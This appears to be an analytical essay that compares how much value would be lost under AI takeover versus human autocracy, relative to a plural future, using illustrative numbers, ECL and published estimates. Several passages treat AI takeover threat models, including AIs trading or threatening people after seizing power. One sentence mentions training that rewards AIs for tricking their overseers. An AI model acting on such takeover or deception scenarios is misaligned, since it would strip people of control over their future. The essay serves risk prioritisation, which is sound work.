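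In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden guesses that his decisions give at least a tenth as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If the correlation were only a tenth as strong, sharing would be a mistake in the million-agent example because it would bring in only about $7. For the dictator, though, dividing a multiplier of 10^30 by ten would make no practical difference. DiGiovanni's objection refutes the case for consensium only if the correlation with other kinds of agent is almost zero, or if there are far fewer such agents than Forethought supposes.

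The ruler would also have to work out what those agents want without hearing from them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows the others' values or circumstances, but everyone must settle on the same compromise. A superintelligent AI could probably make better guesses than we can. Davidson thinks AIs would handle such matters more competently than humans, though he adds that a human who followed AI advice could do as well.

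### What would people on Earth get from it?

ECL gives a ruler reason to promote values that are common among the agents he correlates with, which may not be common on Earth. An evaluator with unusual values gains only if enough of those agents share them. She has more reason for hope if she mainly wants to prevent suffering. Finnveden suggests that many aliens might share our dislike of suffering even if few share our detailed ideas of a good life. If ten times as many agents shared the dislike, but their decisions correlated half as much with ours, efforts to reduce suffering would count for five times as much as before.

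Finnveden also thinks that ECL might persuade a misaligned AI to leave humanity something like a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. This would require some distant agents to care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours, and to prefer this to other uses of the same resources.

ECL gives a ruler a reason to cooperate only if he cares about what happens in places he will never see. The dictator who leaves other galaxies alone because they don't interest him would have no reason to cooperate with anyone there. A ruler who wants to fill the whole universe with something leaves no surplus, but ECL gives him a reason to use resources for what others value. An AI with goals that apply everywhere may be a better candidate for such cooperation than most human dictators, provided that its decisions correlate with those of agents who value something the evaluator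 also values.

### One AI or many?

An AI takeover might leave many AIs in charge, and if their values differed, they could trade with one another. A million copies of one model would count as a single power-holder in the representation formula, but AIs trained for different purposes might count separately. Davidson expects AIs that work in counselling, care and education to get a lot of training in kindness, while those in manufacturing or logistics might get very little. If both kinds held power, the kinder ones could bargain for human interests. The others might agree if people wanted only a few galaxies, since they would be giving up little.

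Suppose each of ten AIs has a 5 per cent chance of caring about humans. If the chances are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. If the AIs all had much the same training, the chance stays close to 5 per cent. MacAskill points out in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies, and a few people within them, currently decide what character AIs have, so the chances may be far from independent.

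If one of several AIs cares about humans, the others could also threaten people to influence it. People would not face this danger under a single AI that was indifferent to them.

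## What does the option of trade do to the comparison between human autocracy and AI rule?

People usually ask which sole ruler would be worse, a human or an AI. Someone deciding where to put her effort also needs to know how much the world would lose if either one replaced a plural future. Suppose she gives a plural future the score P, a human autocracy H and AI rule A. By her values, a human takeover loses P − H and an AI takeover loses P − A. If the ratio (P − A) / (P − H) is 2, an AI takeover loses twice as much as a human one.

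If she had to choose between the two rulers, she would compare only H with A. P matters if she can still help to prevent both. Nobody has measured any of these scores, so the numbers below are illustrations, except for a few published guesses.

### Rulers who never share power

Suppose people's values never converge and neither ruler shares anything. The human's world scores 0.001 and the AI's 0.0005, so the human is twice as good a ruler.

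| Plural future (P) | Loss from human takeover | Loss from AI takeover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.3995 | 1.001 |

If trade gains almost nothing and P is 0.002, a human takeover loses 0.001 and an AI takeover loses 0.0015. The AI takeover's loss is 50% larger, but both are so small that the evaluator has little reason to care who rules. If trade raises P to 0.4, either takeover loses about 0.4. Avoiding a sole ruler is then hundreds of times more important, but the difference between the two rulers is still only 0.0005.

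The ratio stays near 1 only if H is far below P, and some people would dispute that H is so low. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictator could have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. They believed that, under the right conditions, he would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and mostly succeed in creating it. Someone who agrees might set H at 0.3. With P at 0.4, an AI takeover then loses four times as much as a human one.

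### If the ruler might restore a plural future

Now suppose that the human has a 20 per cent chance of restoring a plural future and the AI has a 1 per cent chance. If they don't, their worlds score 0.001 and 0.0005 as before. With P at 0.4, the expected scores are

H = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.081

A = 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0045.

A human takeover now loses about 0.32 and an AI takeover about 0.40, or 1.24 times as much. The difference is small even though the human is 20 times as likely as the AI to restore a plural future, because the human probably won't restore one either.

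In general, if a ruler restores a plural future with probability r and otherwise leaves a world worth h, the expected loss is (1 − r) × (P − h). When h is tiny for both rulers, the ratio is close to

(1 − the AI's chance) / (1 − the human's chance),

which is 0.99 / 0.80 in this example. P has dropped out, so larger gains from trade increase both losses in proportion. The human's chance of restoring a plural future has the most influence, especially when it is high.

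| Human's chance of restoring a plural future | Ratio if the AI's chance is 1% | Ratio if the AI's chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 9.0 |

The quality of the restored future matters too. If the human gives back only enough power to create a future worth half of P, his 20 per cent chance of doing so is worth the same as a 10 per cent chance of P.

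A human ruler who never gives up power might still leave some galaxies to other people. Suppose his world then scores 0.1, while the AI's scores 0.0005. If the plural future's score, P, is 0.4, an AI takeover loses a third more value than a human one. If P is 0.12, it loses six times as much, because the human's world is then nearly as good as the plural future. The more people gain from trade, the less the difference in the rulers' generosity matters relative to the total loss.

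One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* thinks nearly all human takeovers would be "much more recoverable" than most AI ones, because other people can still change a human ruler's mind. Another asks why, since the ruler would have superintelligent advice on how to secure his power. The first commenter grants this, and even that the ruler might become immortal, but still thinks a human is easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligent AI.

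Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, gives reasons to expect any such regime to last. If machines do all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings achieve nothing. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after he died, and if he ruled the whole world, he would have no foreign enemies. These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could force a ruler to share power, so the 20 per cent has to come mostly from the chance that he chooses to, which nobody knows how to estimate.

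An AI could also gain a great deal of power without a takeover. The blog post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doesn't count power that AIs gain by trading with humans as takeover, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Such an AI would be one of the parties in a plural future, and P would already include its gains.

### When a plural future is worse than a sole ruler

Threats could make a plural future worse than an empty one. Suppose they reduce P to −0.1, and the two rulers never share power. The human's world scores 0.001 and the AI's 0.0005, so rule by either, which looked like a loss compared with the plural future, is now a gain of about 0.1.

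The ranking of the two rulers can also reverse. If the human still has a 20 per cent chance of restoring a plural future and the AI a 1 per cent chance, H is about −0.019 and A is about −0.0005. The human is then the worse ruler because he is more likely to bring back a world full of threats. With these numbers, the ranking reverses when P falls below about −0.0016. However, a human who was aware of the danger might restore a plural future only after finding a way to prevent threats.

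This doesn't make autocracy a good answer to threats. Replacing a plural future worth −0.1 with a sole ruler gains about 0.1. If people could instead stop the threats and raise P to 0.4, they would gain 0.5.

An evaluator who doesn't know whether threats will be common has to average P over both cases, weighted by their probability. If P is 0.4 without serious threats and −0.4 with them, a plural future is better than an empty one as long as the probability of serious threats is below 50 per cent. If P is −4 with serious threats, that probability has to be below about 9 per cent.

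The risk of a cruel ruler could change the ranking even if P is high, and Davidson thinks that a human is more likely than an AI to be cruel. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the human ruler creates a world worth −1, and that his world is otherwise worth 0.001. His average is then about −0.019, which is worse than the AI's 0.0005. Such a small chance of cruelty can decide the comparison because both rulers' worlds are otherwise worth almost nothing. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* says that, depending on your values, extinction caused by an AI can be better than rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering. Another thinks that a partly aligned AI might also be worse than one whose alien goals led to extinction.

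A sole ruler could also be better than a plural future even if no one made threats or was cruel. In one essay, Forethought returns to its model in which the value of the future is a product of several factors. Suppose the future has value only if five decisions all go right. If five separate groups each make one decision and are right 60 per cent of the time, all five are right only about 8 per cent of the time. A single ruler who has a 50 per cent chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, does slightly worse on each decision, but the future is worth about six times as much on average.

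This reasoning applies to decisions that bind everyone, such as whether digital minds have rights. It is weaker if groups can make their own decisions in their own galaxies, since one group's mistake would then spoil only its own share. It also does not favour a human ruler over an AI, because either could make all five decisions.

### What have people estimated?

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe The Future* (2022) that the expected value of the future, given survival, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade. By August 2025, when Forethought published those arguments, he had analysed them in more depth and lowered the estimate slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

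That range averages over many ways the future could go if civilisation survives, including some in which a few people hold all the power, so it isn't an estimate of P. If a third of those futures were plural and the rest were worth nothing, an average of 8 per cent would mean that a plural future was worth 24 per cent.

*What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023) asked effective altruists for their best case that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a forum comment on 23 December 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AIs that took over might achieve 10–30 per cent of the value of human control. His estimate for aliens was 50–90 per cent, and he would be fairly happy to hand them the universe. He expects less from AIs that take over because a takeover would be strong evidence that their developers had failed to give them good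 values. He also imagines training that rewards AIs for tricking their overseers.

Barnett found it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs, since AIs learn from human data and aliens don't. Even so, the next day he gave a figure similar to Greenblatt's, putting unaligned AIs built immediately at 15 per cent of the value of aligned ones. But he put aligned AIs built a century later at only 50 per cent, because he cares about the people, communities and values that exist now, many of which would be gone by then. Greenblatt mainly cares about how the resources of the far future are used, so the two figures measure different things and don't confirm each other.

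Neither of them estimated the value of a human autocracy. Greenblatt compared AI takeover with human control in general, which is closer to P than to H. If human control means a plural future worth 0.4, his range puts A between 0.04 and 0.12, about a hundred times higher than the 0.0005 in the earlier examples. An AI takeover then loses 70–90 per cent of the value of P. A human autocrat who has a 20 per cent chance of restoring a plural future, and otherwise leaves almost nothing of value, loses 80 per cent. So someone could accept Greenblatt's estimate, give a human autocrat that chance of restoring a plural future, and find the two takeovers about equally bad.

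These are quick guesses. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about his exact numbers. Greenblatt had spent about a day on the question, and guessed that everyone whose judgement he might defer to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

### Is this a reason to seek power?

If almost any other ruler would waste the universe, the evaluator might try to rule it herself. Forethought gives the example of someone who starts with a billionth of all power and multiplies it a hundredfold. If nobody's values converge, her life's work adds about one part in a million.

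MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with what she could do if convergence were broad. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. She could add a millionth of the possible value by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, since 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001. She could add nearly as much by raising the value of a surviving future by a millionth of the possible value. They think someone who devoted her life to either goal could add more than that, and so achieve more than she would by seeking power.

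Their conclusion depends on how likely she thinks broad convergence is. If she is 99 per cent sure that values won't converge, seeking power is the better choice unless she could add about one part in 10,000 in the world where they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also make an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply her own power. By the same reckoning, the head of an AI company with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming sole ruler could add a thousandth. That is a thousand times as much as the person in their example could add, so their reply is least persuasive for the people most able to seize power.

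The gains from trade give those people a stronger reason to hold back. If a plural future is worth 0.4 by the company head's values, becoming sole ruler adds at most 0.6, and her attempt could help someone else take over. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding but raises the chance that someone else becomes sole ruler by one in 500. On average, she gains 0.0006 and loses 0.0008. Hadshar warns of a scramble in which people try to seize power because they expect others to. But if a plural future were worth almost nothing to her, she would have little to lose by trying. Trade therefore does little to restrain someone with linear values and few allies, whose share of a plural future might be only a thousandth.

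Forethought gives other reasons that don't depend on the value of P. People who pursue what others also want tend to be more successful than people who try to take a larger share for themselves. If she didn't know which person she would be, she would want everyone to have more in total rather than one person to have a larger share. She should also doubt that she would use power as nobly as she now intends. MacAskill doesn't think these reasons are decisive, and notes that abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building influence. He prefers systems that spread power, and methods that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public.

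### Which takeover should people work to prevent first?

The value of preventing a takeover is roughly the reduction in its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Different views about values therefore lead to different priorities.

| What the evaluator believes | P | H | A | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans would converge, but AIs wouldn't | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | An AI takeover loses eight times as much, so it comes first |
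| Nobody would converge, and trade gains little | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Neither takeover loses much, so raising P matters more |
| Nobody would converge, but trade gains a lot | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Both lose the same, so likelihood and ease of prevention decide |
| Threats would ruin a plural future | −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Preventing threats comes first |
| A human ruler may be cruel, and an AI would be partly good | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.1 | A human takeover loses 1.4 times as much, so it comes first |

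If both takeovers would cause the same loss, the evaluator should work on preventing the one whose probability she can reduce more with the same effort. If the human might restore a plural future, and AI takeover would therefore cause 1.24 times the loss, she should still work on preventing human takeover if she can reduce its probability by more than 1.24 times as much as that of AI takeover.

The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. Preventing an AI takeover gains the full 0.4 only if a plural future follows. If half of the worlds that avoid a takeover then end up under a human autocrat who never shares power, preventing the takeover gains only 0.2.

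Alignment work changes the outcome only in worlds where developers barely succeed or barely fail. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that an AI that takes over after alignment barely fails is more likely to have kept some human values. So A is higher in those worlds than in an average AI takeover, and preventing the takeover gains less.

Developers could also try to raise A by giving AIs good values in case they take over. In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25 per cent. If that is right and P is 0.4, raising A by 0.04 would be worth as much as reducing the chance of a takeover by 2.5 percentage points. He thought he might eventually conclude that work on AIs' values is the better option.

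According to Hadshar, whose profile describes the field as of September 2025, 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem and extreme power concentration as "among the most pressing". Such a ranking can be right even if both takeovers would be equally bad, because it also depends on how likely each problem is and how much additional work could achieve. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration and one public grant programme, worth $4 million, which suggests an extra person could make more difference on that problem. But she advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly planned efforts could backfire. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so.

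MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, makes a broader comparison between helping civilisation survive and making the future better if it does. He gives the two roughly similar priority. He thinks improving the future is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on.

Some measures reduce both risks. Hadshar's example is alignment audits, which make it harder for either people or AIs to tamper with an AI system's goals. Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. A sole AI developer would have no competitors to race against, so it might take more care over safety, but whoever controlled it could end up ruling everyone. Forethought thinks plans for a single superintelligence project look worse once people also care about how good the future is.

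Suppose a project would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 15 per cent but raise the chance of a human autocracy from 10 to 18 per cent. Someone who believes only humans would converge, using the scores in the table, would see a gain of 0.04 and a loss of 0.008, so the project is clearly worthwhile for her. Someone who expects large gains from trade and thinks a human ruler has a 20 per cent chance of sharing power would see a gain of about 0.020 and a loss of about 0.026, so she should oppose it.
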